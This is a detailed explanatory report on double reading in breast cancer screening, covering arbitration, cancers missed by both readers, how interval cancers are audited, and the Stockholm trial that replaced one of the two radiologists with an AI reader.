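None of these studies assigned women at random to have one reading or two. The English and Dutch researchers estimated what single reading would have achieved from the first reader's decisions, but those readers knew that a colleague would also look. Someone working alone might read more carefully, or might flag more mammograms for fear of missing a cancer. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their radiologists would read in the same way without this safety net. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues give a similar warning, according to Yee, in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*

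Many second readers also knew what the first had decided. Only 12 of the 33 English centres in the 2018 study hid the first reader's decision. In the wider trial that supplied its data, Cooper and colleagues found that just 34% of women had a blinded second reading. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, second readers tried not to look at the first opinion but could see it. Second readers in the Dutch panel study could probably see the first opinion too, since non-blinded reading was usual in the Netherlands at the time. That would help explain why the radiologists disagreed on only 0.5% of mammograms.

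When the second reader copies the first reader's flag, the case usually skips arbitration, so these studies probably understate how many recalls arbitration could remove. Among the English women with blinded second readers, the first reader flagged 5.1% and the centres recalled 4.0%. This drop is larger than in the full data, though differences between centres may explain part of it.

The English estimate of extra cancers is more reliable, because those cancers come from mammograms that the first reader cleared, and second readers in the trial flagged such mammograms about equally often whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. The older Dutch estimate is less reliable. The second reader added only 7% of the cancers, compared with 11.7% in the later study with blinded readers, but the programme switched from film to digital images between the two studies, which may also have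 contributed to the difference.

### Whether the extra cancers matter

An extra cancer is worth finding only if it would eventually have caused harm. The cancers that only the second reader flagged in England looked less dangerous on average. They were more often ductal carcinoma in situ, where the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. The invasive cancers, which had spread into the surrounding tissue, were smaller, had reached fewer lymph nodes and tended to be of lower grade, meaning that their cells looked less abnormal. Lower-grade cancers usually grow more slowly. The table combines figures from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues with the grades that Yee reports.

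| | Cancers flagged by the first reader | Cancers flagged only by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| In situ | 22.0% | 30.5% |
| Mean size of invasive cancers | 16.7 mm | 14.2 mm |
| Invasive cancers of grade 1 (lowest) | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Invasive cancers of grade 3 (highest) | 20.9% | 14.9% |
| In situ cancers of low grade | 8.9% | 17.0% |
| In situ cancers of high grade | 63.9% | 56.9% |

The Dutch results were similar. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged, 59% were grade 1, compared with 40% of those the first reader flagged. The differences in tumour size, lymph node status and the share of in situ cancers were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

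One reason may be that clusters of calcium specks, the usual sign of in situ cancer, are easy to overlook. In Norway, 25% of the cancers on which readers disagreed showed only such specks, compared with 18% of those that both readers flagged.

This matters because some in situ cancers never progress, and treating those means surgery, and often radiotherapy, without benefit. Nobody knows what proportion never progress, but Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues cite estimates from 20% to 91% in *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* (2026). About 190 of the 627 extra English cancers were in situ, so on those estimates between 38 and 174 of them were overdiagnosed, or 6% to 28% of all the extra cancers. Some of the small invasive cancers would probably have been harmless too.

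For screening as a whole, *Mammographic screening*, a review of benefits and harms, gives a projection that about one in seven screen-detected cancers is overdiagnosed among women aged 50 to 74 who attend every two years. An independent British review, quoted in Hackney's (2016) master's thesis on arbitration, estimated that screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year in the UK and leads to unnecessary treatment for about 4,000 women. If the cancers found by the second reader are milder than average, the balance of benefit and harm from finding them is probably worse than these figures suggest.

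But the difference in type is fairly modest. Roughly 64% of the extra cancers in England were invasive cancers of grade 2 or 3 or high-grade in situ cancers, compared with about 73% of those the first reader flagged. Smaller size is poor evidence of overdiagnosis, because a small tumour may be a dangerous one caught early, which is the purpose of screening, but lower grade is harder to explain by early detection.

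Interval cancers would be better evidence than the number of extra cancers found, because finding only harmless cancers would not reduce the number of women who later develop symptoms. The European Commission panel pooled three studies and found 22% fewer interval cancers with double reading, which suggests that some of the extra cancers were not harmless. This evidence is weaker than it looks because in one of the studies, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, every woman had two readings. Nobody could count the interval cancers that single reading would have left, so that study's figure must be an inference.

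English women also had fewer false alarms than they would have had on the first reader's decision alone, which is a benefit even if every extra cancer was harmless. This is a good argument for arbitration, but not for reading every mammogram twice, since a second look at only the flagged ones would have the same effect. The case for a second reading of every mammogram therefore depends on the extra cancers it finds. These probably justify it, since most were of a type that doctors would not want to leave untreated, but no study has shown how many deaths it prevents.

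### The European recommendation

The European Commission panel recommends double reading conditionally, meaning that it thought the benefits probably outweigh the harms but did not think the evidence justified a firm instruction to every programme. It rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate overall, but it varied between outcomes.

| Per 1,000 mammograms | Single reading | Double reading | Certainty |
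|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 4.6 | 5.0 | Moderate |
| Interval cancers | 2.2 | 1.7 | Moderate |
| Women recalled | 60.3 | 65.1 | Low |
| False alarms | 55.4 | 59.8 | Low |

The panel found no estimates of the effect on deaths from breast cancer, and its evidence on false alarms was mixed. The pooled studies behind the table suggest about four more false alarms per thousand with double reading, while a separate analysis of three studies suggests ten fewer, and either result could be due to chance. One would expect mixed results from pooling programmes with such different rules for handling disagreement between readers.

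Of the panel's 20 voting members, ten called the benefit of double reading small, nine called it moderate and one abstained. Fifteen voted that the overall balance probably favours double reading, and two that it clearly does. The panel gave the lack of studies using digital mammograms as its reason for not making a strong recommendation. It estimated cancer detection from seven studies, which did not include the one by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. That study used digital mammograms and covered more women than the seven combined. Including it would have strengthened the evidence on detection, though like the others it has no randomised comparison.

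In July 2026, the European Commission guideline still listed the recommendation as conditional, with moderate certainty. By then it also suggested adding AI support to double reading, but advised against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for both AI recommendations as very low.

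## Cancers missed when both readers agree

Mammograms that both readers clear never reach arbitration, so it cannot correct a miss that the two readers share.

Some of the best data on these cases come from Norway, where Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed 487,118 women for two years after two radiologists had independently read their digital mammograms (*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*). Of the 3,024 cancers the programme found through recall, both radiologists had flagged 2,327 and only one had flagged the other 697. Another 911 cancers appeared before the next screen, which found 2,016 more.

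| Result of the first screen | Women | Interval cancers | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Next-round cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers cleared the mammogram | 437,096 | 735 | 1.7 | 1,650 |
| Consensus dismissed the case | 30,242 | 117 | 3.9 | 277 |
| Recalled, but tests found no cancer | 16,756 | 59 | 3.5 | 89 |

The last column covers only the 392,677 women whom the researchers could follow to their next screen.

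Women dismissed at arbitration had more than twice the risk of an interval cancer of women cleared by both readers, and the difference remained after adjustment for age and for whether it was a woman's first screen. But the cleared women outnumbered the dismissed women by 14 to one, so they had 81% of the interval cancers. Perfect arbitration could have prevented at most 13% of the interval cancers.

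The interval cancers in cleared women were also more serious than those found through recall. Their median size was 19 mm, compared with 13 mm for screen-detected cancers. About 40% had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 22%, and only 4% were in situ. Overdiagnosis is therefore much less of a concern with these cancers than with the extra cancers that a second reader finds.

### What happens to dismissed women

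The older Norwegian study found one interval cancer for every 345 dismissals, compared with one for every 258 in the newer data. When cancers found in the next screening round are included, the newer figure becomes one later cancer for every 77 dismissals. That is still a lower rate than the English figure of one in 28, as one would expect from Norway's low threshold.

The risk of interval cancer after dismissal also seems to depend on how many radiologists flagged the mammogram. Of the 3,234 women flagged by both radiologists but dismissed at consensus, 20 developed an interval cancer, or 6.2 per 1,000. Among the 27,008 dismissed women flagged by only one radiologist, the rate was 3.6 per 1,000. Twenty cancers are too few for a firm conclusion, but a programme that arbitrates mammograms flagged by both readers has some reason to be more cautious about dismissing them.

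A cancer diagnosed later is not always the finding that the reader flagged. Martiniussen and colleagues counted results by woman, not by breast, so some of the cancers may have been in the other breast. They cite an earlier Norwegian review of interval cancers in women who had been recalled and then cleared, in which only 43% of the cancers matched the finding that had led to the recall.

The researchers suggest that programmes could invite dismissed women back after one year instead of two. About 13 per 1,000 dismissed women had a cancer by the end of the next screen, roughly twice the usual yield of a Norwegian screen, so the extra mammograms might find a fair number of cancers. But some of those cancers would not yet be visible after a year. The extra screen would also cause more false alarms, and it would not help the women whom both readers had cleared.

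### Whether the two readers err independently

If two readers make their mistakes independently, the cancers they find can be used to estimate how many they both miss. The method, called capture-recapture, also applies to factory inspection, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes it for two inspectors who check the same items. It needs three counts: the defects that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found. Under independence, the first inspector catches the same share of the defects that the second missed as of those that the second caught. It follows that:

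missed by both = (found only by the first × found only by the second) ÷ found by both

The following estimate uses counts from Martiniussen and colleagues, who did not make this calculation themselves. They do not report how the 697 cancers flagged by only one reader were split between first and second readers. An even split gives the highest possible result, 348.5 × 348.5 ÷ 2,327, or about 52. Each reader would then have missed about 13% of the cancers, and both would have missed 13% of 13%, or 1.7%.

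The actual number seems to be about three times the limit under independence. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reports that when radiologists review the screening mammograms of women with interval cancers, they typically classify 20% to 25% of the cancers as missed. At that rate, both readers missed 147 to 184 of the 735 interval cancers in cleared women.

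The limit of 52 is slightly too low because it leaves out cancers that one reader flagged and consensus dismissed. There were 97 such interval cancers, and including them raises the limit to 68. Also including next-round cancers raises the limit to 116, but raises the number missed by much more. *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* (Tsuruda, Hovda and colleagues, 2020) reports that Norwegian reviewers judged 22% of screen-detected cancers to have been missed at the previous screen. That share of the 1,650 next-round cancers is about 360, which brings the total missed to more than 500.

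The estimate has several weaknesses:

- Reviewers know, or suspect, that a cancer is there. They may call a sign visible that no reader could reasonably have acted on, or mistake a harmless shadow for the start of a tumour that did not yet exist.
- The 20% to 25% comes from reviews of all interval cancers, including those in women whose cases arbitration had dismissed. Those cancers were probably visible more often. If half of the 176 Norwegian interval cancers that followed a dismissal or a false alarm were visible, the same overall share would leave only 94 to 140 missed cancers among the 735.
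- The reviews come from many programmes, some of which still used film.

The lowest of these figures is still above 68, so the errors probably do coincide, but the threefold difference is only a rough guide.

A trial in Oslo allows a better test because it could show that the cancers were present on the day of the screen. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås et al., 2023) reports on 24,301 women who had both an ordinary digital mammogram and tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to show the breast in thin slices. Four radiologists read each woman's images separately. Two used only the ordinary mammogram, one of them with older software that marks suspicious spots, and the other two also had the tomosynthesis images.

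On the ordinary mammograms, both readers flagged 123 cancers and only one reader flagged another 52. If the readers' misses were independent, both would have missed five or six cancers, but tomosynthesis revealed 55 that both had missed. Not all of these were reading errors. When radiologists later re-examined the ordinary mammograms, they could not see nine of the cancers and found only vague signs of another 19. They judged the remaining 27 actionable, meaning that the readers should have detected them. Hindsight may have inflated that figure too, but it would have to account for about four-fifths of the 27 to reduce the number to five or six.

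### Why the errors coincide

Two readers can miss the same cancers without influencing each other, because some cancers are harder to see. Suppose a programme screens women with 1,000 cancers, of which 800 are easy to see and 200 are hard. Each reader independently catches 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones.

| Cancers | Number | Both readers flag | One reader flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
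| Easy | 800 | 722 | 76 | 2 |
| Hard | 200 | 18 | 84 | 98 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 160 | 100 |

Applying the formula to only the cancers that the readers found gives an estimate of about nine missed by both. The true number is 100, almost all of them hard to detect. Blinding the second reader would not help, because these readers are already independent. A third reader of the same kind would catch about 30 of the 100, but only by rereading every cleared mammogram.

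Dense tissue can make a cancer hard to see. In *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, two radiologists examined the earlier mammograms of 204 breast cancer cases. Of the cancers they could not see even in hindsight, 83% were in dense breasts, compared with 62% of those they classed as missed. So dense tissue seems to make cancers impossible for any reader to see more often than it leads readers to overlook visible ones. Adding readers can do little to find these hidden cancers, but a different kind of image may help, as it did in Oslo.

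Other cancers are visible but easy to misjudge. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* distinguishes misperception, where the radiologist does not notice the cancer, from misinterpretation, where the radiologist notices it but thinks it is harmless. A second reader should help most with lapses of attention, because both readers are unlikely to have one on the same mammogram. But if a cancer looks like normal tissue, the second reader may well make the same judgement as the first.

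It is not clear whether readers more often overlook a cancer or see it and dismiss it. *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme* (Chen, Dong and Gale, 2014) covers three sets of difficult test cases, each read by about 700 British readers. In roughly three-quarters of the misses, the reader reported the mammogram as normal rather than benign, which suggests that many had not noticed anything. But in Oslo, readers who missed a cancer on an ordinary mammogram had spent a median of 48 seconds on it, compared with 32 seconds for normal mammograms, so some of them had probably seen the cancer and decided not to flag it.

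Both readers also work under the same conditions. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, all six radiologists in the later test found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. If the rarity of cancer makes readers less willing to flag a doubtful sign, it will affect both readers.

Shared training could have a similar effect, though the evidence is weaker. In *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms* (2024), Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues had 20 radiologists from China and 16 from Australia read 60 mammograms of dense breasts. They then trained a model for each country to predict from the image which areas its radiologists would most often get wrong. The Chinese model predicted false alarms fairly well, ranking a difficult area above an easy one more than 80%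 of the time. For missed cancers, the figure was about 67% for the Chinese model and 50% to 60% for the Australian model, where 50% is chance. The test set contained 21 tumours, so it was unlikely to show a clear pattern of misses.

Pairing readers who have different weaknesses might reduce the number of cancers both miss. In *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*, Beam, Sullivan and Layde (1996) formed 131 pairs of American radiologists and found that some complemented each other well, while others detected few extra cancers and added many false alarms. Adding a more experienced reader did not always help. It is hard to know in advance which pairs will work. In *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023) compared six pairing rules, based on readers' detection and flagging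 rates, in 3.6 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. None did significantly better than random pairing.

An AI reader also misses some of the same cancers as human readers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI system that read first missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the human second reader missed.

### What reviewers see on the earlier mammograms

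Most reviews sort interval cancers into three groups. A true interval cancer was not visible on the screening mammogram, a minimal-signs cancer showed faint signs, and a missed cancer was obvious. Reviewers in Oslo and Bergen further divided the faint signs into those that were suspicious and those too vague to act on. The 2026 Bergen figures come from *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), and the Australian figures come from *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023).

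| Review | Interval cancers | Missed | Minimal signs | Not visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, nationwide | 788 | 28% | 32% | 39% |
| Oslo, ordinary mammograms | 51 | 2% | 29% | 69% |
| Oslo, tomosynthesis | 51 | 8% | 35% | 57% |
| Bergen, tomosynthesis (2026) | 46 | 17% | 41% | 41% |
| Australia, first screens | 12 | 42% | 33% | 25% |

In Oslo, the reviewers judged 13 of the 51 interval cancers (25%) actionable on tomosynthesis, but only six (12%) on ordinary mammograms. Four of the 13 were missed cancers and nine had suspicious minimal signs. Catching all 13 would have lowered the interval cancer rate from 2.1 to 1.6 per 1,000 women, the most that better reading of the same images could have achieved. More than half of the interval cancers were not visible on either kind of image.

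The share of cancers missed is not a reliable basis for ranking programmes, because some of these reviews are tiny and the result depends heavily on what the reviewers know. Houssami and Hunter describe an Italian experiment in which six radiologists reviewed the same 20 interval cancers, mixed with 80 normal mammograms, three times. In the first round, they did not know that any interval cancers were included, and they classified 24% as missed on average, with individual reviewers ranging from 10% to 40%. The average rose to 33% when they knew, and to 42% when they also had the mammograms taken at diagnosis.

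*In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, a Belgian study of tumours that had been missed twice in normal screening, found the same effect. Its reviewers classified 19% of the tumours as clearly visible when they had clinical information, but 12% when they had the images alone.

Hiding the diagnosis only partly solves the problem, because reviewers who expect to find cancer flag more women, healthy or not. In an earlier review in Bergen, Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024, *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*) took the previous screening images of 91 women whose cancers were found at the next round and mixed them with images of other women, including 90 who had stayed healthy. At least two of the five reviewers flagged 43% of the next-round cancers, which alone would suggest many misses, but at least two also flagged 48% of the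 healthy women. Reading this way in a real programme would find some cancers earlier but send about half the healthy women to arbitration. When given full information, the same reviewers classified 19% of the next-round cancers as missed, along with one of 19 interval cancers.

Whether a cancer was missed or truly new seems to make little difference to survival after diagnosis. In the Norwegian review, women with missed interval cancers had a risk of death 1.31 times that of women with true interval cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 2.23. Missing a cancer may still be harmful, since a review of old mammograms cannot show how the same women would have fared if they had been diagnosed a year or two earlier.

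### How a service audits these misses

Records of disagreement are easy to collect but reveal little about cancers that both readers miss. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, last reviewed in 2024, is a template for a yearly audit of cancers that one reader flagged and the other cleared. The target is for these to make up 5% to 15% of all cancers found. The audit can reveal a reader who often misses what colleagues see, but a service could meet the target while both readers overlook the same cancers, or because second readers copy the first reader's flags. Norway's 23% would be above the target range, although its independent readings are a strength.

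To find shared misses, a service has to work backwards from later cancers. In England, *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, updated in July 2025, calls for a review within six months of diagnosis. The steps are in an NHS flowchart, *Breast screening*, updated in 2024. The service confirms the diagnosis and obtains the pathology reports, then compares the screening mammogram with the one taken at diagnosis. Without a diagnostic mammogram, it records the cancer as unclassifiable. Otherwise the reviewers choose one of three categories, which *Interval cancers and duty of candour* defines as follows:

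- **Satisfactory:** the screening mammogram looked normal or benign.
- **Satisfactory with learning points:** the cancer is visible with hindsight, but was difficult to perceive and not obviously malignant.
- **Unsatisfactory:** the appearance was obviously malignant.

If the reading was unsatisfactory, the duty of candour requires the service to tell the woman what went wrong, investigate and offer a formal apology.

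The third category used to cover any appearance suspicious of malignancy. The stricter wording alone would reduce the number of unsatisfactory readings, so a service that compares its results over time must allow for the change. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* reports about 1,200 false negatives, or 20% of interval cancers, most of them visible only with hindsight. It also reports that screening units classify cases differently, so comparisons between units are also unreliable.

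A good review limits hindsight as far as possible. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, the reviewers looked at the screening mammogram before they saw the diagnostic one. A Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, mixed the interval cancers with 90 normal mammograms and had three radiologists judge them independently before any discussion. A service that mixes in normal mammograms should report how many of them its reviewers flagged, because flags on the cancers mean very little if the reviewers also flag half of the normal mammograms, as in Bergen.

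The choice of reviewers matters too. Davis's *Regional Interval Cancer Protocol*, the Northern Irish guidance, calls for at least two readers and preferably all of them, which makes the review useful for training. Norway's nationwide review paired screening centres at random. Panels of five radiologists, two from each centre and one who attended every session, classified the cases by consensus or majority vote. This approach takes more resources, but it reduces the temptation to excuse a colleague, and the shared radiologist helps keep the standard consistent.

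For each cancer, the service should record whether both readers cleared the mammogram, arbitration dismissed the case, or tests after a recall missed the cancer, because each calls for a different remedy. It should also review the earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were found at the next screening round. By the Norwegian estimates above, these cancers include about twice as many shared misses as interval cancers do, although the tumours are usually smaller when found.

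In the hypothetical programme that screens 10,000 women a year, both readers would have called the mammogram normal in about 24 of the 30 interval cancers, and five or six of those 24 would have been visible. Readers can learn from these cases which signs they tend to overlook, but there are far too few to judge any one reader.

A service that wants faster feedback could add known cancers to its readers' ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, and count how often both readers clear them. The researchers suggest this could become a routine form of audit. It would need safeguards to keep invented patients out of the real records, and the results would depend on how difficult the chosen cases were. But because the service would already know which mammograms showed cancer, it could measure shared misses under real working conditions without waiting two or three years. A service could also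 have AI recheck the mammograms that both readers cleared, which might find some of the missed cancers before they cause symptoms.

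## Replacing one radiologist with AI

An AI system can replace one of the two radiologists. The AI and the remaining radiologist each read every mammogram, and arbitration settles their disagreements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists two other ways to use AI in double reading. AI can decide how many radiologists read a mammogram, or mark suspicious areas for both radiologists as they read. Replacing a reader is the simplest change to organise, because the rules for arbitration and recall can stay the same.

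### How a score becomes a flag

AI readers are usually neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns from large numbers of examples. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one called Transpara. Version 1.7 was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including more than 10,000 showing cancers that a biopsy had confirmed or that readers had earlier missed. Transpara outlines suspicious areas and scores each from 1 to 100. It also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10, and any area that scores 60 or more puts the examination in the top category.

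Insight MMG, made by the South Korean company Lunit, scores each image for how abnormal it looks, and the highest score becomes the score for the examination. A hospital in Stockholm tested the system with a threshold of 53.4, which researchers had set beforehand using older mammograms. If a woman's four images score 10, 15, 40 and 60, the AI flags her mammogram because of the 60. If another woman's images all score 50, the AI clears hers, even though every view looks somewhat suspicious.

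The AI's score is not the probability that a woman has cancer. The AI flagged 3,162 women in Stockholm, and tests found cancer in 246 of them, or about 8%.

Older software, known as computer-aided detection, also marked suspicious spots, but a radiologist looked at the marks and made every decision. Early results were poor. *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* (Ridley, 2005) reports a British estimate that one reader with the software would take more time than two readers without it. An American study from 2007, which the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2008) describes, found more false alarms and no significant gain in sensitivity. The software did better in a British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2008), which randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, a single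 reader with software, or both. Nearly all the women were assigned to both, and NEJM Clinician reports usable results for 28,204 women. Of the 227 cancers found, double reading detected 199 and the single reader with software detected 198, but the recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with the single reader. Double reading found 29 cancers that the single reader missed, and missed 28 that the single reader found.

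### The Stockholm trial

ScreenTrustCAD was the first large test of AI as an independent reader in a working screening service. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 who attended Capio Sankt Göran Hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. The study excluded a further 2,763 women because they had breast implants, for which the AI had not been validated. These women made up almost 5% of those eligible, and a service that used AI in the same way would still need two radiologists to read their mammograms.

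Two radiologists and the AI assessed each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. These two were not always the original readers, and they could see the AI's score and the areas it had outlined.

Since all three readers assessed every woman, the researchers could compare four reading strategies on the same mammograms. For each strategy, they counted how many women the readers flagged, and how many of those women were recalled after the consensus discussion and how many had cancer. The strategy combining one radiologist with AI always used the first radiologist's decision.

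| | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI | AI alone | Two radiologists plus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 4,104 (7.4%) | 4,972 (8.9%) | 3,162 (5.7%) | 6,002 (10.8%) |
| Women recalled | 1,629 (2.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 861 (1.5%) | 1,716 (3.1%) |
| Women who had a biopsy | 386 | 403 | 349 | 414 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
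| Share of recalled women with cancer | 15% | 17% | 29% | 16% |

The trial mainly tested whether one radiologist plus AI would find nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. The researchers allowed a loss of up to 15%, or 37 of the 250 cancers, because an earlier study had found a 15% difference in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists. This margin was generous, but the result did not depend on it, since one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 9% more.

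The researchers could measure this small difference because they compared the strategies on the same women. If they had instead randomly assigned half the women to each strategy, they would have expected to detect about 125 cancers in one group and 130 in the other. A gap of five would have been too small to distinguish from chance differences in how many women in each group had cancer.

### The cancers gained and lost

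Replacing the second radiologist with AI loses the cancers that only that radiologist flagged and gains those that only the AI flagged, for a net gain of 11 cancers. Subtracting one strategy's totals from another's gives the size of each group.

| | Lost: flagged only by the second radiologist | Gained: flagged only by AI | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 1,030 | 1,898 | +868 |
| Women recalled | 160 | 87 | −73 |
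| Women who had a biopsy | 11 | 28 | +17 |
| Cancers found | 8 | 19 | +11 |
| In situ cancers | 2 | 8 | +6 |
| Invasive cancers | 6 | 11 | +5 |
| Invasive cancers over 2 cm or in lymph nodes | 1 | 5 | +4 |

Both radiologists had cleared the mammograms of all 19 women in the middle column, so standard double reading would have missed these cancers. In each case, the AI had marked the place where the biopsy later found the cancer.

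The evidence that AI is better than a second radiologist comes from these 27 cancers. If the two were equally good at finding what the other readers missed, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 8 would occur by chance about one time in 20. The researchers called the combination of one radiologist and AI superior, which seems slightly too confident. There is much stronger evidence that it was not much worse than two radiologists.

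Eight of the 19 cancers gained (42%) were in situ, compared with 22% of the cancers that the two radiologists found. Some of these eight might never have caused harm. But five of the 19 were invasive cancers that were already larger than 2 cm or had reached the lymph nodes, and few doctors would want to leave those for another two years. The numbers are too small to tell whether AI generally finds milder or more dangerous cancers than a second radiologist.

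A service that looks only at its total number of cancers detected could easily overlook the eight lost cancers. Nobody would know which women had them, because the radiologist who would have flagged them no longer reads those mammograms. Some of these women would come back with symptoms, and a review might then classify the cancer as visible on the screening mammogram. A service that replaces a reader with AI should expect such cases even if its detection rate rises.

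Keeping both radiologists and adding AI would avoid this loss, but to find eight cancers, the second radiologist would have to read about 50,600 mammograms that the first radiologist and the AI had both cleared. That is about 6,300 readings per cancer, compared with roughly 1,220 for an ordinary second reading in England. English services find about twice as many cancers per thousand women, but that explains only part of the difference. Using all three readers also sent 46% more women to consensus than using two radiologists.

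### Why flags rose and recalls fell

With one radiologist plus AI, flags rose by 21% but recalls fell by 4%. Flags rose because the AI and the radiologists raised different false alarms. At least one radiologist had also flagged 227 (92%) of the 246 cancers that the AI flagged. The AI flagged 2,916 women in whom the programme found no cancer, and a radiologist had also flagged only 1,037 (36%) of them. Readers who tend to agree on cancers but not on false alarms make a useful pair, provided that arbitration resolves their disagreements.

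Replacing the second radiologist with AI added more flags than it removed, but recalls fell because radiologists dismissed most of the extra flags in consensus discussions. They recalled only 5% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, compared with 16% of those whom only the second radiologist had flagged. The replacement therefore added 87 recalls and removed 160. Of the women whose recalls were added, 22% had cancer, compared with 5% of those whose recalls were removed.

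This result may not carry over fully to a service that has removed a radiologist. When the AI alone flagged a mammogram in the trial, the consensus group knew that two radiologists had cleared it, which Dembrower and colleagues think made the group more likely to dismiss the flag. In a service with one radiologist and AI, only one radiologist would have cleared it. Arbitrators might then take the AI's flag more seriously and recall more women, which could also find more cancers.

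The 250 cancers credited to two radiologists may differ slightly from the number the hospital would have found without AI. The consensus group could see the AI's output for every case, including those that only radiologists had flagged, and would not have had this information in ordinary double reading. It could have helped the group to recognise some cancers or led it to dismiss others.

### Reading by AI alone

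AI alone found 246 cancers, four fewer than two radiologists, and led to 47% fewer recalls. It missed 23 cancers that the radiologists found and detected 19 that they missed. On these numbers, using AI alone looks like an excellent trade-off. According to Nicholls in *One AI, one radiologist*, the Stockholm hospital is now looking into it.

But the trial tested AI-only reading less directly than it tested the combination. The consensus group had the radiologists' judgements when it considered the 3,162 cases the AI had flagged. It recalled 61% of the women whom a radiologist had also flagged and 5% of those flagged only by the AI. In an AI-only service, arbitrators would have to judge all 3,162 cases without knowing which ones a radiologist would have flagged, so they might recall many more healthy women or dismiss some of the cancers.

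About 94% of women would also get an all-clear without a radiologist looking at their images. Dembrower and colleagues say that such a service must first find a way to account for earlier mammograms, current symptoms and previous cancers. It would also have to settle who is responsible for a missed cancer and how new radiologists would learn to read mammograms.

### What the trial cannot show about interval cancers

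A paired trial can measure how many cancers each reading strategy finds, but not how many interval cancers would follow each one. In the Stockholm trial, two radiologists and AI read every woman's mammograms, so there were no separate groups in which to compare interval cancers.

Suppose only the AI flagged a small tumour, and doctors removed it. If two radiologists had read the mammogram instead and missed the tumour, the woman might have found a lump a year later, had the tumour detected at her next screen, or died of something else without noticing it. Because the tumour was treated, researchers cannot know which would have happened. The same applies to a tumour that only the second radiologist flagged. To see whether an arrangement reduces interval cancers, researchers need to compare separate groups of women, each screened in one way and preferably assigned at random.

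Follow-up of the Stockholm women can still answer some narrower questions. The 1,811 women whom only the AI had flagged were dismissed at consensus, and later diagnoses would show how many had a cancer that the AI may have detected correctly. Interval cancers in women whom all three readers cleared would help to estimate how often AI and radiologists miss the same cancers. The researchers planned to follow the women for 23 months and to examine the dismissed cases. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports that Dembrower expected interval cancer results by June 2025, but none seem to have been published.

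The results may also not apply elsewhere, because the trial took place at one hospital, with one make of mammography machine, one version of one AI system and 11 radiologists who had a median of 17 years' experience. In 2020, three of the researchers compared three commercial systems on Swedish images and chose the most accurate, so a less accurate system might do worse. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's study costs but had no role in the design or analysis.

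### After the hospital adopted AI

The hospital has used one radiologist plus AI for routine screening since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023), the Stockholm medical university where several of the researchers work. The radiologist still reads without seeing the AI's output. At a December 2024 conference, Dembrower compared the first nine months of full use with a similar period before the pandemic. The results in the table are from AuntMinnie, and the dates are from Imaging Technology News (2024). The last row shows reported cancers divided by women screened.

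| | Two radiologists, July 2018 to March 2019 | One radiologist plus AI, July 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 16,217 | 26,629 |
| Women flagged | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| Women recalled | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Cancers found | 93 | 154 |
| Cancers per 1,000, as reported | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Cancers per 1,000, from the counts | 5.7 | 5.8 |

As in the trial, more women were flagged and fewer were recalled, which eases the worry that arbitrators would recall many more women when only one colleague had cleared a case. The reported 15% rise in cancer detection is much less certain. The reported rates do not match the reported counts, and detection calculated from the counts hardly changed. Before the change, 7.7% of flagged women reportedly had cancer, which fits a detection rate of 5.7 per thousand rather than the reported 4.8. Even a rise from 4.8 to 5.5 per thousand could be due to chance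 in groups of this size.

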